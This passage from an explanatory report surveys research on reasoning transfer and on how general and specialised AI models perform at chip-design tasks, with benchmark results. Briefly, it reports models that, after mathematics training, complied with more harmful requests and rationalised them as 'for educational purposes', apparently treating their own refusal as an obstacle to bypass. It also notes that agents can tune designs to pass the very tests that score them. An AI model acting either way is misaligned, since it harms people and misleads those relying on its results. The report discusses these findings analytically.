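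Their averages need some care. On a planning test, both copies jumped from 10.7% to over 65%, and a better answer format may explain much of that. Without that test, the average for non-mathematical reasoning hardly moves with fine-tuning (36.6% to 37.5%) but still reaches 46.2% with reinforcement learning. (The paper prints 60.0% as the reinforcement-learning average with the planning test included, but the four scores average 51.0%.)

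Huan and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning preserves other abilities because it changes the model less than fine-tuning does. On mathematics questions, reinforcement learning shifted the model's internal representations less than half as far as fine-tuning did. But the size of the change can't be the whole explanation, because on everyday tasks the two methods shifted the representations almost equally far, yet scores averaged 53.2% after reinforcement learning and 21.1% after fine-tuning.

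Later experiments suggest that transfer was weak because the fine-tuning stopped too early. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained the same base model on 20,480 worked mathematics solutions. After one pass through the data, they saw the same weak transfer as Huan and colleagues. When they continued for eight passes, scores in other fields dipped, recovered and then rose above the starting level. The LiveCodeBench score ended at 55.1%, up from 37.5%, and the graduate-level science score at 63.3%, up from 44.1%.

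The results also depended on the quality of the solutions and the size of the model. When Ren and colleagues replaced the solutions with shorter, patchier ones written by people, the LiveCodeBench score fell to 20.4%. A 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or nothing from the good solutions, even in mathematics.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues found that the usual comparison is also unfair because reinforcement learning typically uses eight attempts at each problem, while fine-tuning uses one solution. When they gave fine-tuning the same number of attempts, about 138,000 in total, including some 98,000 with wrong final answers, it transferred about as well as reinforcement learning. It did better still when 90% of the solutions came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning and 10% from a stronger model, so the best result still depended on reinforcement learning.

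Mathematics training can thus improve code and science by either route, at least in models that are already capable enough. Part of what transfers seems to be a way of working through problems. Ren and colleagues also trained models on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, using solutions full of trial, error and checking. The game teaches no science or programming, yet the 14-billion-parameter model's science score rose by 9 points and its LiveCodeBench score by 6.

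Unwanted habits transfer too. After the mathematics training, the models complied with more harmful requests, often after justifying them with phrases such as "for educational purposes". Ren and colleagues suspect that a model that has learned to look for ways round obstacles may treat its own refusal as one more.

### Where transfer stops

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest negative result. Hu and colleagues tested 18 existing models before and after reinforcement learning. Scores rose by an average of 2.9 points in the fields the models had trained on and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere. In a controlled experiment, they then trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from mathematics, code or knowledge-heavy subjects. Mathematics training helped with code, but neither mathematics nor code training helped with the group of tests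 covering law, finance and medicine.

The average over the 18 models is unreliable, since the 7-billion-parameter version of one coding model lost 23 points outside its training field while the 14-billion-parameter version gained 24. Format may also be distorting these results. One finance model fell from 3.3% to 1.3% on a medical test whose only answers are yes, no and maybe, so even before the extra training it scored far below chance. The controlled experiment is better evidence, but its main model is small, and in Ren's experiments only the smallest model failed to transfer.

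Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, measured transfer among four fields. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of a 4-billion-parameter model, each on 5,000 problems from a single field, then tested each copy on all four. One field was logic problems about characters who always lie or always tell the truth, and another was puzzles of 36 other kinds.

| Training field | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
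|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores at the start | 36–42% | 8–11% | 20–22% | 2–3% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 19.6% | 30.3% | 5.9% |
| Science | 62.6% | 36.9% | 25.9% | 3.9% |
| Logic | 60.6% | 21.5% | 97.7% | 6.2% |
| Puzzles | 58.4% | 29.2% | 32.9% | 29.0% |

Every kind of training raised mathematics scores by 18 to 26 points, but only logic training produced a high logic score. The science scores are less informative. The questions have four options, so a score of 19.6% is still below the 25% expected from guessing, and the whole science gain from mathematics training could come from learning the answer format.

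Cheng and colleagues found the same division with six fields and larger models, of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Training in other fields improved the models at mathematics, code and science, but they needed specific training to improve at logic, predicting a program's output and reading tables. The researchers think training transferred easily to the first three fields because the base models had already seen so much of them. *Where and What to Reward?*, a 2026 study, supports this explanation. It found that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat prompts, with another model scoring the replies, improved mathematics and code almost as much as mathematics training did.

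A gain in mathematics is poor evidence of transfer, because nearly any training produces one. Gains in unfamiliar fields would be more convincing, but they are much smaller. Even in familiar fields, models improved less on hard problems than on easy ones. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports more negative results. Mathematics training brought only marginal gains in code and science, and it made larger models worse at logic puzzles.

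RTL probably falls between the two groups. It resembles code, which benefits from training in other areas, but like the neglected fields, it is scarce in public text.

Training in a second field can also reduce a model's skill in the first. In Yang's experiments, a model trained on mathematics and then science scored 83% on the mathematics test and 41% on the science test. A model trained in the reverse order scored 78% in mathematics and 25% in science. Training on the fields together usually avoids this problem, and Cheng and colleagues found that a model trained on all six fields together mostly matched or beat the single-field models. A developer that wants a model skilled in both mathematics and circuits therefore has little reason to rely on transfer if it can train on both.

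### Work habits in coding agents

Engineering takes many steps, and some of the strongest evidence of transfer comes from agents. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, using reinforcement learning on 1,700 coding tasks. The reward was the share of hidden checks that the model's work passed, or zero if the model broke anything that had worked before. Partial credit lets the model learn even from tasks it never finishes.

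The model improved on all six outside benchmarks. It rose from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of repairs and changes to real software, and from 67.4% to 82.0% on a set of command-line tasks. It completed five of 20 very long projects, up from one. Four of the benchmarks came out after the researchers had collected the training tasks, which makes overlap unlikely.

Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model learned "a way of finishing work" and little new knowledge. Before training, the typical failed attempt on one benchmark already passed 86% of the target tests. In one case the model had built almost an entire feature but put two functions in the wrong place, and 16 of 137 tests failed. After training, it kept better track of the requirements and checked its work more independently. The training set contained no hardware emulators, but on a hardware task the model wrote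 one in Python and compared it, one instruction at a time, with its design in Verilog, a common language for RTL.

The researchers closely examined only the tasks that the model had newly learned to solve, so their explanation for the improvement is less certain than the scores. The model probably didn't improve just by persisting for longer, at least on the two benchmarks where they counted steps, because the trained model took 24% to 35% fewer steps.

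More surprisingly, a different model's SWE-Bench Pro score rose by 5.8 points after training on 363 office tasks that included no programming (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026, *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*). A companion paper, *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), says that explicit rewards for effort may explain some of the change in how often the model attempts and finishes tasks. All three papers come from Surge AI, which sells training data and so benefits if small sets of expert tasks have wide effects.

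For chip design, these results suggest that a general agent may already have good checking habits when it first works on a circuit, but not that it will know how to lay one out.

### o3 and the hand-tuned o1-ioi

Companies often have to choose between a specialised model and a newer general one. That comparison is much less controlled, because the two models usually differ in age, size and training as well as specialisation.

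*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes o1-ioi, a specialised system that OpenAI built from its general model o1 for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. OpenAI  added further reinforcement learning on programming and a hand-designed procedure for selecting solutions. The system wrote 10,000 solutions for each part of a problem, grouped those that behaved alike on test inputs, ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 solutions.

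On the contest site CodeForces, o1 was rated 1673. The extra training raised this to 1807, and adding the full selection procedure raised it to 2214, so three-quarters of the gain from specialisation came from choosing among solutions. An early version of o3, OpenAI's next general model, then reached 2724 without the procedure. On the 2024 olympiad problems, o1-ioi scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem. A later version of o3 scored 396 under the same limit, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

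The general model, o3, was newer than the specialised system. OpenAI had trained it with more reinforcement learning, but it needed fewer attempts per problem, about 1,000. Both systems could run code. During training, o3 had also developed its own way of checking answers, which was to write a simple but slow program and compare its output with that of the fast one.

o3 overtook o1-ioi without a contest strategy written by people, but probably not without training in programming. OpenAI doesn't say how much of o3's extra training was on code. The result shows that hand-made procedures can become obsolete quickly, and tells us much less about whether a model can become good at programming by studying something else.

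### Specialised models for chip design

Nvidia's ChipNeMo, from 2023, is an early example of domain adaptation in chip design. Nvidia further trained Llama 2, a family of general models from Meta, on internal design documents and code. The largest version beat GPT-4 at answering engineers' questions and writing scripts for design tools. GPT-4 was OpenAI's best model at the time, but it had not trained on Nvidia's internal documents. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, so the amounts of computation can't be compared.

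*Micius-Flash* (2026) describes a more recent specialised model with 27 billion parameters. Its developers trained four specialist models, for chip knowledge, hardware code, technical images and tool use, and then trained a single model to imitate all four. The closest baseline is Qwen3.8-27B, a general model of the same size, which the paper also treats as the specialised model's starting point.

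The averages below are unweighted and cover 12 hardware-code benchmarks. PyHDL-Eval tests hardware design in Python-based languages, and Rule2DRC tests the ability to turn a factory's layout rules into checking scripts.

| Test | Qwen3.8-27B | Micius-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 hardware-code tests | 49.2% | 64.2% | 63.8% | 72.3% |
| PyHDL-Eval | 19.6% | 65.8% | 53.7% | 74.5% |
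| Rule2DRC | 4.9% | 48.3% | 34.6% | 75.5% |
| The other ten | 56.6% | 65.6% | 67.8% | 71.7% |
| Chip knowledge | 42.5% | 49.7% | 67.7% | 88.0% |
| Chip tasks for agents | 45.2% | 62.4% | 57.3% | 87.3% |

Domain training raised scores by an average of 15 points at this size, but half of the gain came from the two tests with unusual formats. The gain on the other ten averaged 9 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a general-purpose open model, did about as well as the specialist overall, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did better on most of the tests. OpenAI had already released a newer model by the time the report came out in November.

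The specialist beat GPT-5.6 Sol on two of the 12 code tests and matched it on a third. Its weakness was clearer in chip knowledge, where training on carefully organised semiconductor material added only 7 points and the larger general models were still far ahead.

These comparisons don't equalise computation, because the developers ran nearly every model at its highest reasoning setting, which can mean very different amounts of computation in different models. The developers also wrote the knowledge and agent tests. The pipeline that generated the training data added new material based on the model's failures in evaluation, which could favour the model on tests built around the same view of the subject.

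Test scores also leave out much of the work that comes after writing the code. In a demonstration, the model took an image-processing circuit from its specification to a finished layout. The first layout was too slow, so the model read the timing reports, split a long calculation into stages and met a target of 100 million clock cycles a second. The model did real, iterative engineering here, but this is a single case that the developers chose.

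The design-software company Cadence announced specialised models called Maestro in October 2026, with early access for selected customers before the end of the year. Downing (2026), in *Cadence reveals Maestro, fine-tuned AI models*, reports the company's claim of up to 30% higher quality and up to five times the token efficiency of "a general-purpose AI model". Developers usually charge by the token, which is a fragment of text. These are Cadence's own best-case figures. The headline claim doesn't identify the general model, so readers can't tell from it whether Maestro would beat the newest one, or whether the two had the same tools and computing budget.

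### A shared job in protein design

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Specialised biology models usually do this work. In laboratory tests, proteins based on designs by GPT-6.2, then OpenAI's newest model, showed evidence of binding to five targets. About 11% of the designs worked, according to UA.News.

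Specialised models still helped to supply the proteins' sequences and choose which candidates to test, so the 11% is a result for the combination and doesn't show that a general model beats a specialised one with equal tools. The result still suggests that a general model can take over the planning before it can replace every specialised part, much as a chip-design agent can rely on existing software for placement and routing.

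### When a specialised lead lasts

A specialised model's lead over general models is most vulnerable in fields with plenty of public problems and automatic marking. Programming contests have both, so OpenAI could put more of the same kind of training into its next general model, and o1-ioi's advantage disappeared. Writing short pieces of RTL is similar because simulators can mark the results, although there are fewer public examples.

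A specialised model keeps its lead over general models for longer when it is trained on private data, because a newer general model still hasn't been trained on a company's past designs. Cadence lets customers run Maestro on their own computers and train it further on their own designs, which is useful to companies that won't send those designs to an outside developer. But a general model can also look up private documents while it works, if the company allows it. The specialised model's advantage should therefore last longest where the relevant knowledge is spread over thousands of past designs and no single document explains it.

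A specialised model can be worth using because it is cheaper, even when it no longer produces better results. A company can run a 27-billion-parameter model on modest hardware and let it make many attempts at each problem. If each attempt had an independent 60% chance of success and a simulator could recognise a correct result, at least one of two attempts would succeed 84% of the time. In practice the gain is smaller, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same problems. Extra attempts also help little with decisions that no program can check.

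A specialised model has a large but less durable advantage in unusual formats. Micius-Flash's biggest gains over Qwen3.8-27B were on two tests that use such formats, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than Micius-Flash on both. A larger general model may have seen more examples of these formats, or may be better at following an unfamiliar manual.

Developers can also rebuild a specialised model whenever a better general one appears. ChipNeMo started from Llama 2 and Micius-Flash from a much newer model, which still gained substantially from domain training. This is some evidence against the prediction, drawn earlier from Yudkowsky's argument, that extra training in a field will lose its value as general models improve. But the two projects used different data and tests, so their gains can't show whether that value is shrinking. To find out, researchers would have to give the same chip-design training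 to increasingly capable general models and measure how much each gained.

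## How general-purpose models do on chip-design tests

General-purpose models now solve nearly all short RTL exercises, at least when they can check and correct their work. They still often fail on larger circuits and on layout.

### Short exercises

Two older tests, VerilogEval and RTLLM, consist of short exercises. A model reads a description of a small circuit and writes the RTL in Verilog. A simulator then compares the circuit's outputs with those of a correct version. The solutions to VerilogEval's 156 problems average 16 lines.

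*ChipCraftBrain* (Eryilmaz, 2026) describes six specialised agents, all running Anthropic's Claude models, that together solved 150 to 154 of the 156 problems in each of seven runs. *Kolpona* (2026) reports 94.9% on VerilogEval and 92.0% on RTLLM for a system built on Qwen3.8-27B, the general model that Micius-Flash also started from. By itself, Qwen3.8-27B scored 73.1% and 66.0%. Some of the difference comes from direct edits to the model's neurons, but a single agent with tools had already reached 85.3% on VerilogEval.

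High scores on VerilogEval are weak evidence that a model can design chips. The circuits are tiny, and the problems come from HDLBits, a public practice website, so models may have seen solutions during training.

### Larger modules

*ChipBench* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collects 44 modules that are more realistic than those in earlier tests. Some are self-contained, some use smaller modules as parts, and some come from open-source processors. The solutions average 62 lines, but they need 14 times as many logic cells as VerilogEval's. GPT-4o, which solves about 65% of VerilogEval and RTLLM, scored 10% on ChipBench. The best single models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, scored 30.74%.

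That average gives three categories equal weight, although one has only six modules. Opus solved 37% of the self-contained modules, 33% of those with parts and 22% of the processor modules. Solving one more module in the six-module category would have raised its average by more than five points.

Opus scored 13.33% at writing reference models in Python. These are programs that predict what a circuit should do, so engineers can check the hardware against them. Opus got 40% of the self-contained ones right and none of the others.

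ChipBench scores mostly rise from one generation of models to the next. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 8%, GPT-4o 10%, GPT-5 25% and GPT-5.2 26%. One exception is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 1% on Verilog, below the far smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The format of its Verilog answers may explain the low score, since it matched Opus at writing Python models.

By November 2026, Kolpona had reached 66.7% on ChipBench, and Qwen3.8-27B alone scored 56.7%. Kolpona's confidence interval of 48.8% to 80.8% fits 20 successes out of 30, so the test probably covered only the self-contained modules. If so, these scores should be compared with Opus's 37%. Qwen's result is still good progress in ten months for a fairly small model, but it amounts to only about six more modules than Opus completed. Even ChipBench's modules are much shorter than a typical industrial module, which Yu and colleagues put at more than 10,000 lines.

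### CVDP and the effect of repeated correction

Nvidia's hardware engineers wrote the 783 problems in CVDP (Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems), which cover writing new RTL code as well as changing, debugging and testing existing code. At its release in June 2025, the best model solved 34% of a set of 302 code-writing problems with one attempt per problem. *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (Yubeaton, Garg and Hegde, 2026) reports 58.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 50.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, apparently on the same 302 problems.

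Progress looks slower on the 78 problems in which a model writes a whole module from a description. *Verilog generation on CVDP cid03*, a May 2026 table on the tracking site Wizwand, lists GPT-5.5 at 44% and GPT-4o, a 2024 model, at 39%, a difference of about four problems. Such a small gap is hard to reconcile with GPT-4o's poor result on ChipBench, so it needs confirming.

Scores are far higher when an agent can correct its mistakes. Eryilmaz's system solved 286 of the 302 problems when given up to five rounds of error messages. Nvidia tested three open models in ACE-RTL, an agent that writes RTL, simulates it, diagnoses errors and tries again. In one comparison, GLM 5.2 rose from 44.0% alone to 94.3% with the agent, and Kimi K2.6 rose from 68.6% to 97.1%, which narrowed the gap between them from about 25 points to about three. Nvidia's own model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, which it had trained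 on artificial RTL tasks, scored 65.7% alone, slightly below Kimi, but solved every problem with the agent.

*ACE-RTL* (2026) reports that several models trained specifically for RTL did well on earlier tests but poorly on CVDP, which has harder problems. One of them, OriGen-7B, solved 19% of the CVDP problems that start from a description.

These scores for agents aren't directly comparable with scores for single attempts. According to Eryilmaz, the original ACE-RTL could make up to 150 attempts at each problem. If an agent's error messages come from the tests that decide its score, the agent can also adjust its design to pass those tests without making the design fully correct.

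Tools don't help every model. On a separate set of CVDP problems meant for agents, a simple harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 37% to 43% but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 47% to 42% and Kimi K2.5's from 34% to 22%. Gemini's score recovered when Yubeaton and colleagues instructed it to read every file, plan its changes, make them and then test them. In the simple harness, Gemini had run the simulator directly in 27% of its successful attempts and 8% of its failures. Testing probably helped, although Gemini may have reached the testing stage more often on easier problems.

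Comparing results over time will need some care because the industry group Si2 revised the CVDP benchmark in June 2026, with changes aimed at agents (Si2, *Summary and Key Improvements in CVDP 1.1.0*). Si2 then opened a public leaderboard that will mark independently verified results, according to Berke's *Introducing the LBC-bench Leaderboard* (2026).

### AIChipBench

*AIChipBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the much bigger job of building circuits that run language models, which is a self-improvement task. The models were small and included versions of Llama 3.2, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. The researchers' own designs run from 6,843 to 31,884 lines, hundreds of times the length of a VerilogEval solution.

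The benchmark has two tracks. On the correctness track, an agent had 5 to 30 hours, depending on the task, to write the register-transfer-level (RTL) code for a fixed structure of modules. It could simulate the design and run public tests. After it submitted, the researchers ran hidden tests with new inputs, resets partway through and memory delays. The design passed only if every output and stored value was exactly right. An agent also failed if it ran out of time, tool calls or tokens before submitting.

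On the optimisation track, agents started from a correct design and had to make it at least 5% faster while keeping it correct and adding no more than 2% to its area.

The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. All four ran in the same harness at medium reasoning effort. Each model made 472 attempts on the correctness track and 384 on the optimisation track, and further experiments brought the total to 9,136 attempts.

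| Model | Built a correct design | Kept a given design correct | Kept it correct and improved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 260 of 384 | 151 of 384 |
| Opus 5.5 | 55.9% | 212 of 384 | 111 of 384 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.8% | 199 of 384 | 123 of 384 |
| Fable 5.1 | 48.3% | 294 of 384 | 184 of 384 |

Sol was best at building a correct design and Fable was worst, but Fable was best at improving one. Fable did better than Astra at this because it broke fewer designs. It kept 77% of them correct, compared with 52% for Astra, and each model improved about 62% of the designs it kept correct.

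The improved designs were typically 12% to 17% faster, compared with about 12% for the researchers' own optimised versions of two of the designs. Of the agents' 569 improvements, 495 still met the target after software had placed and routed the circuits.

All 1,536 optimisation attempts started with a correct design, but 571 ended without one. In 377 of those 571, the agent hit a limit while its circuit was still broken. An engineer would normally keep the last working version to fall back on.

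### Comparing the order with general scores

Published general scores allow only partial comparisons among the four models. GPT-6 Astra is a newer generation than GPT-5.6 Sol and had strong coding scores at its release, but Sol did better on both AIChipBench tracks. In Anthropic's table from November, Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 on coding (FrontierCode) and behind it on computer use (OSWorld). On AIChipBench, Astra and Fable were nearly level at building designs, and Fable was well ahead at improving them. Sol scored slightly higher than Opus 5.5 at finding and patching security bugs in Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026), 76.3% to 74.6%, and also beat Opus on both chip tracks.

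Sol's lead over Astra is some evidence that a better general model isn't always a better chip designer. But four models are too few to show much. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so even if chip scores and a general index ranked them identically, that would happen by luck one time in 24. All four are also leading models, and the narrow range of ability among them would hide much of any relationship.

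Fable's last place at building designs is not robust either. Some tasks had more attempts than others, and if every task counts equally, Fable's pass rate is 52.2% and Astra's is 52.4%. In a separate experiment with the same four models, in which every attempt started from one small design, Fable did better than Sol, passing 445 of 864 attempts to Sol's 385.

Wang and colleagues also multiply the two tracks' average pass rates to get an overall score. Fable (25.0) and Sol (24.5) scored well above Astra (16.8) and Opus (16.5). The researchers randomly split the task instances into halves 200 times, and Fable and Sol were the top two in both halves every time. Their lead therefore isn't explained by the particular instances, but it could still be explained by the harness or the reasoning setting.

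### Errors in stored state

Much of the difficulty lay in values that the circuit stores for later steps. At each step, a language model reads one token, scores every possible next token and saves some results in a cache. If a result is ready but the next part of the circuit is busy, a faulty design may save the result again on each clock tick while it waits, leaving extra entries in the cache. The token it produces at that step is still correct, but the error reaches the output when a later step reads the cache.

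Wang and colleagues built a tiny circuit with this fault. The stored values first went wrong at step 2, the scores at step 5 and the chosen token at step 6, so a test that checked only the first five tokens would miss the fault. A one-line change fixed it by making the circuit save a result only after the next part had accepted it. A partial fix that protected the entries but not their count made every output in the public tests correct, even though the stored count was still wrong.

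To find out how much it helps to see such faults, the researchers repeated three tasks with different feedback from failed tests.

| What the agent learned | Attempts that passed |
|---|---|
| Which output was wrong | 144 of 384 |
| Which output was wrong, and whether stored values were wrong | 208 of 384 |
| Which stored value went wrong first, and what it should have been | 295 of 384 |

The most detailed feedback raised every model's pass rate on every task by 25.0 to 46.9 percentage points compared with feedback on outputs alone. It also cut the working time per successful design from 13.4 hours to 6.5.

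Extra detail about the error helped agents more with repairing faults than with finding them. When agents knew only that some stored value was wrong, they found the fault in 142 of 169 cases and repaired it in 87. When they also knew where that value was, they found the fault in 151 of 166 cases and repaired it in 123.

This experiment is stronger evidence than the ranking of the models, because the same models attempted the same tasks and only the feedback changed. On these tasks, better feedback roughly doubled the pass rate, while the choice of model made almost no difference. With the most detailed feedback, each of the four models passed 73 to 75 of its 96 attempts.

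### Larger jobs and hidden faults

Agents did better when they had a working design to adapt. Agents using four of the language models started either from a scaffold, which is a working circuit to modify, or from interfaces, which specify each module's inputs and outputs but leave most of the circuit unwritten. They passed 408 of 704 attempts from a scaffold and 239 of 704 from interfaces. Successful designs typically added about 2,000 lines to a scaffold and more than 20,000 to interfaces.

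Lack of time explains some of the drop, since 260 of the 465 failed attempts to build from interfaces ended when the agent reached a limit. Circuit size also matters, because agents passed 71% to 81% of attempts when they built a much smaller circuit from interfaces.

The number of steps a circuit had to run correctly made a similar difference. In the experiment that started from one small design, the pass rate fell from 87.5% for a single step to 39.9% for 16 steps. With 50% more time, tool calls and tokens, the pass rate for 16 steps was 58.7%.

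The pass rates above overstate how often the agents built a fully correct circuit, because a faulty design could still pass the final tests. Wang and colleagues took 69 designs that had passed and ran each on 32 new sequences. Forty-five of the 69 failed at least once within the number of steps that the original tests had covered. Most were nearly right, since 96% of all the sequences ran perfectly. The researchers' own designs never failed. Of the 85 failures, 57 involved memory delays or a reset after the circuit had been running, and only nine came from new text alone.

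Other RTL tests share this weakness. *LLMs in Digital EDA* (Youngman, Sestito and Prodromakis, 2026) cites a finding that 44.2% of designs that passed simulation failed a mathematical check of whether they matched the intended circuit.

### From RTL to layout

In AIChipBench, ordinary software did the placement and routing after the agents had finished. In *Can AI Agents Really Complete RTL-to-GDS?*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents run the rest of the process themselves, using commercial design tools to turn the RTL of PicoRV32, a small open-source processor, into a finished layout. The researchers compared four models and three kinds of agent at two target speeds.

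Written guidance on chip design helped the agents understand individual stages, but they still did not reliably complete the whole process. Many physical faults came from commands that worked in one version or mode of a tool but not in another. Agents that got equally far could differ by a factor of 141 in cost-efficiency, which relates a design's quality to its cost and running time.

*PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026) reports a similar gap across 353 layout tasks. The 11 models tested were much better at understanding the concepts than at applying them with real tools.

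Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Last Mile of Circuit Design*, tested AI agents on two late stages of chip design with PostEDA-Bench, a set of 145 tasks. In some tasks, the agent repairs violations of a factory's layout rules, such as a wire that is too narrow. In others, it adjusts a design to meet targets for power, performance or area. The table below gives the best success rate on each kind of task.

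| Task | Best success rate |
|---|---|
| Repair violations that the researchers had inserted | 85.50% |
| Repair violations left by design software | 36.66% |
| Meet one target | 64.56% |
| Balance two or three targets | 20.00% |

Some agents pursued the target they were missing and made another one worse, so they ended further from a good design than they started.

No model led on every kind of task. Gemma-4-31B, an open model with 31 billion parameters, met a single target 65% of the time, compared with 39% for GPT-5. On tasks with several targets, switching to a harness that uses statistical search to choose which settings to try raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-122B, another open model, from 4% to 20%, but lowered GPT-5's from 11.5% to 5%. Rankings from one harness might therefore not hold in another.

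A general-purpose model has also completed every stage of the design process. Hsu (2026) used Claude Sonnet in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to go from a plain-language specification to a layout for a 1.55-gigahertz circuit in 2 hours and 34 minutes. The work needed only one workstation and a subscription costing at most $200 a month. However, a single demonstration doesn't show how often the model would fail.

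Build-A-Chip-Bench, which the developer ChipAgents introduced in October 2026, could provide a broader test. According to Wang and colleagues, agents start with a description of the computing work a chip must do, choose an architecture and carry the design through to a layout, which the benchmark scores on power, performance and area. Most RTL tests leave out the choice of architecture.

There is less evidence on analogue design, in which circuits handle continuously varying voltages. Researchers have used an agent to generate the ring of external connections for a chip with both analogue and digital parts, and have taken the design as far as manufacture. That agent relied on a fixed sequence of steps and a specialised knowledge base, so the result is weak evidence of what a general model could do alone.

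### Distance from programming, slow tools and poor feedback

Models may do worse on large circuits and layouts because these are further from the ordinary programming they trained on. But the tools are also slower on these tasks and often give less useful feedback. If poor feedback is the main obstacle, better tools could raise scores without improving the models.

In *From Natural Language to Silicon*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) partially test whether models' performance depends on how close a design language is to ordinary programming. They gave three general models the same 202 short tasks in six languages, some based on ordinary programming languages. The models had up to two rounds of repairs after a failed simulation. The table combines the three models' results and counts designs that never reached simulation as failures.

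| Language | Ordinary language it is based on | Designs that passed simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Verilog | None | 517 of 606 (85%) |
| VHDL | None in common use | 374 of 606 (62%) |
| Chisel | Scala | 322 of 606 (53%) |
| Bluespec | None in common use | 322 of 606 (53%) |
| PyMTL3 | Python | 259 of 606 (43%) |
| C for hardware | C | 33 of 606 (5%) |

Models seem to do best in the hardware language with the most public examples, even though it looks less like ordinary code than C or the Python-based language does. The C result is misleading because the software that converts C into Verilog produces circuits with start and finish signals that the tests weren't designed for. The Python-based result is more informative, although the software for that language is still unfinished.

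On ChipBench, most models did better in Python than in Verilog on self-contained modules, but nearly all of them failed on every processor module. Knowing Python does not help much when the difficulty is working out what a circuit does on each clock tick.

Scarce training data is therefore a more plausible obstacle than unfamiliar syntax. Youngman and colleagues estimate that hardware code makes up less than 0.1% of public code. Records of how RTL turns into a physical layout are even scarcer, partly because they take a lot of computation to produce. Layouts are also geometric, which makes them hard to represent as text. In PostEDA-Bench, giving agents a picture of the layout improved their repairs.

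AIChipBench's experiment shows directly that poor feedback holds agents back on RTL tasks. Slow tools also hold them back by using up the available time. One round of checking and synthesis on one of the smaller designs takes 162 minutes, so an agent with 12 hours can complete only four rounds.

Better feedback may not be enough for layout. In PostEDA-Bench, agents' success rate fell from 85.50% on violations that researchers had inserted to 36.66% on those that design software had left behind, even though agents received the name of each broken rule and the coordinates of the fault in both cases. The violations left by the software needed more geometric reasoning, and repairing one could take several dependent changes. Researchers could separate the effect of feedback from the difficulty of the repairs by giving agents the same layout faults with more or less detailed explanations, as Wang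 and colleagues did for RTL.

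## AI in industrial chip design

OpenAI has used its general-purpose models on circuits that later went to a factory. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, which covers its own Jalapeño chip, some circuit blocks from the chip company AMD, and two small open-source processors. Companies check a circuit far more thoroughly before manufacturing it than a benchmark does, so these results deserve some weight. But companies choose which successes to announce, so the results can't show how often the models fail.

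### Smaller circuits in Jalapeño

Jalapeño is an inference chip, meaning it runs language models that have already been trained. Its vector unit applies one operation to a whole list of numbers, and its matrix unit multiplies tables of numbers. OpenAI's models proposed new arithmetic circuits for both units.

*AI开始优化芯片“大脑* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), reports that one redesigned multiplier takes up about 15% less area and finishes in one clock cycle instead of two. A redesigned adder also takes up about 15% less area but still needs two cycles. OpenAI estimates that the models' changes shrank the logic of the vector unit by about 13% and that of the matrix unit by about 10%, and says that tests of the manufactured chip confirmed the improvements.

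These percentages refer to standard cells, the ready-made logic gates that synthesis software combines into a circuit. They exclude large blocks of memory, so the whole chip shrank by a smaller percentage. For example, if the two units' gates filled 40% of the chip, the changes would have freed 4% to 5% of its area.

Synthesis software already simplifies logic, but a language model can find more to remove. *OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限*, an article on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, explains how with its own example, a circuit that multiplies 16 pairs of 8-bit integers and adds up the products. An engineer can connect the adders in a chain, where each one needs the previous one's result, or in a tree, which adds the products in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, until one total is left. Both arrangements need 15 additions, but the longest path goes through 15 adders in the chain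 and only four in the tree.

The circuit also needs registers, which hold values from one clock tick to the next. Each of the 16 products has 16 bits, so registers placed before the tree must hold 256 bits. The first layer of additions produces eight 17-bit sums, or 136 bits, and the second produces four 18-bit sums, or 72 bits. Moving the registers later saves area, but more arithmetic then has to finish in the preceding clock cycle. Synthesis software has little freedom to make such changes once the RTL has fixed the registers and arithmetic units, but a model that rewrites the RTL can change both.

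Moving a register can also break the chip. The old register may have held a result while the next part of the circuit was busy. If nothing in the new version holds that result, the circuit may lose it or send it twice, much like the faulty cache in AIChipBench. A test that never makes the circuit wait won't reveal the fault. Engineers can use software that starts the old and new versions from a reset and tries to prove that both behave as the interface requires for every permitted sequence of inputs.

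OpenAI started using models on Jalapeño in early 2025. 雷峰网 reports that the model was o3-mini, while 凤凰网 reports that it was GPT-4o. o3-mini is more likely, because OpenAI had just released it as a small model for mathematics, science and coding. Both models are far behind those of late 2026, but the one OpenAI used still found savings that the engineers had missed.

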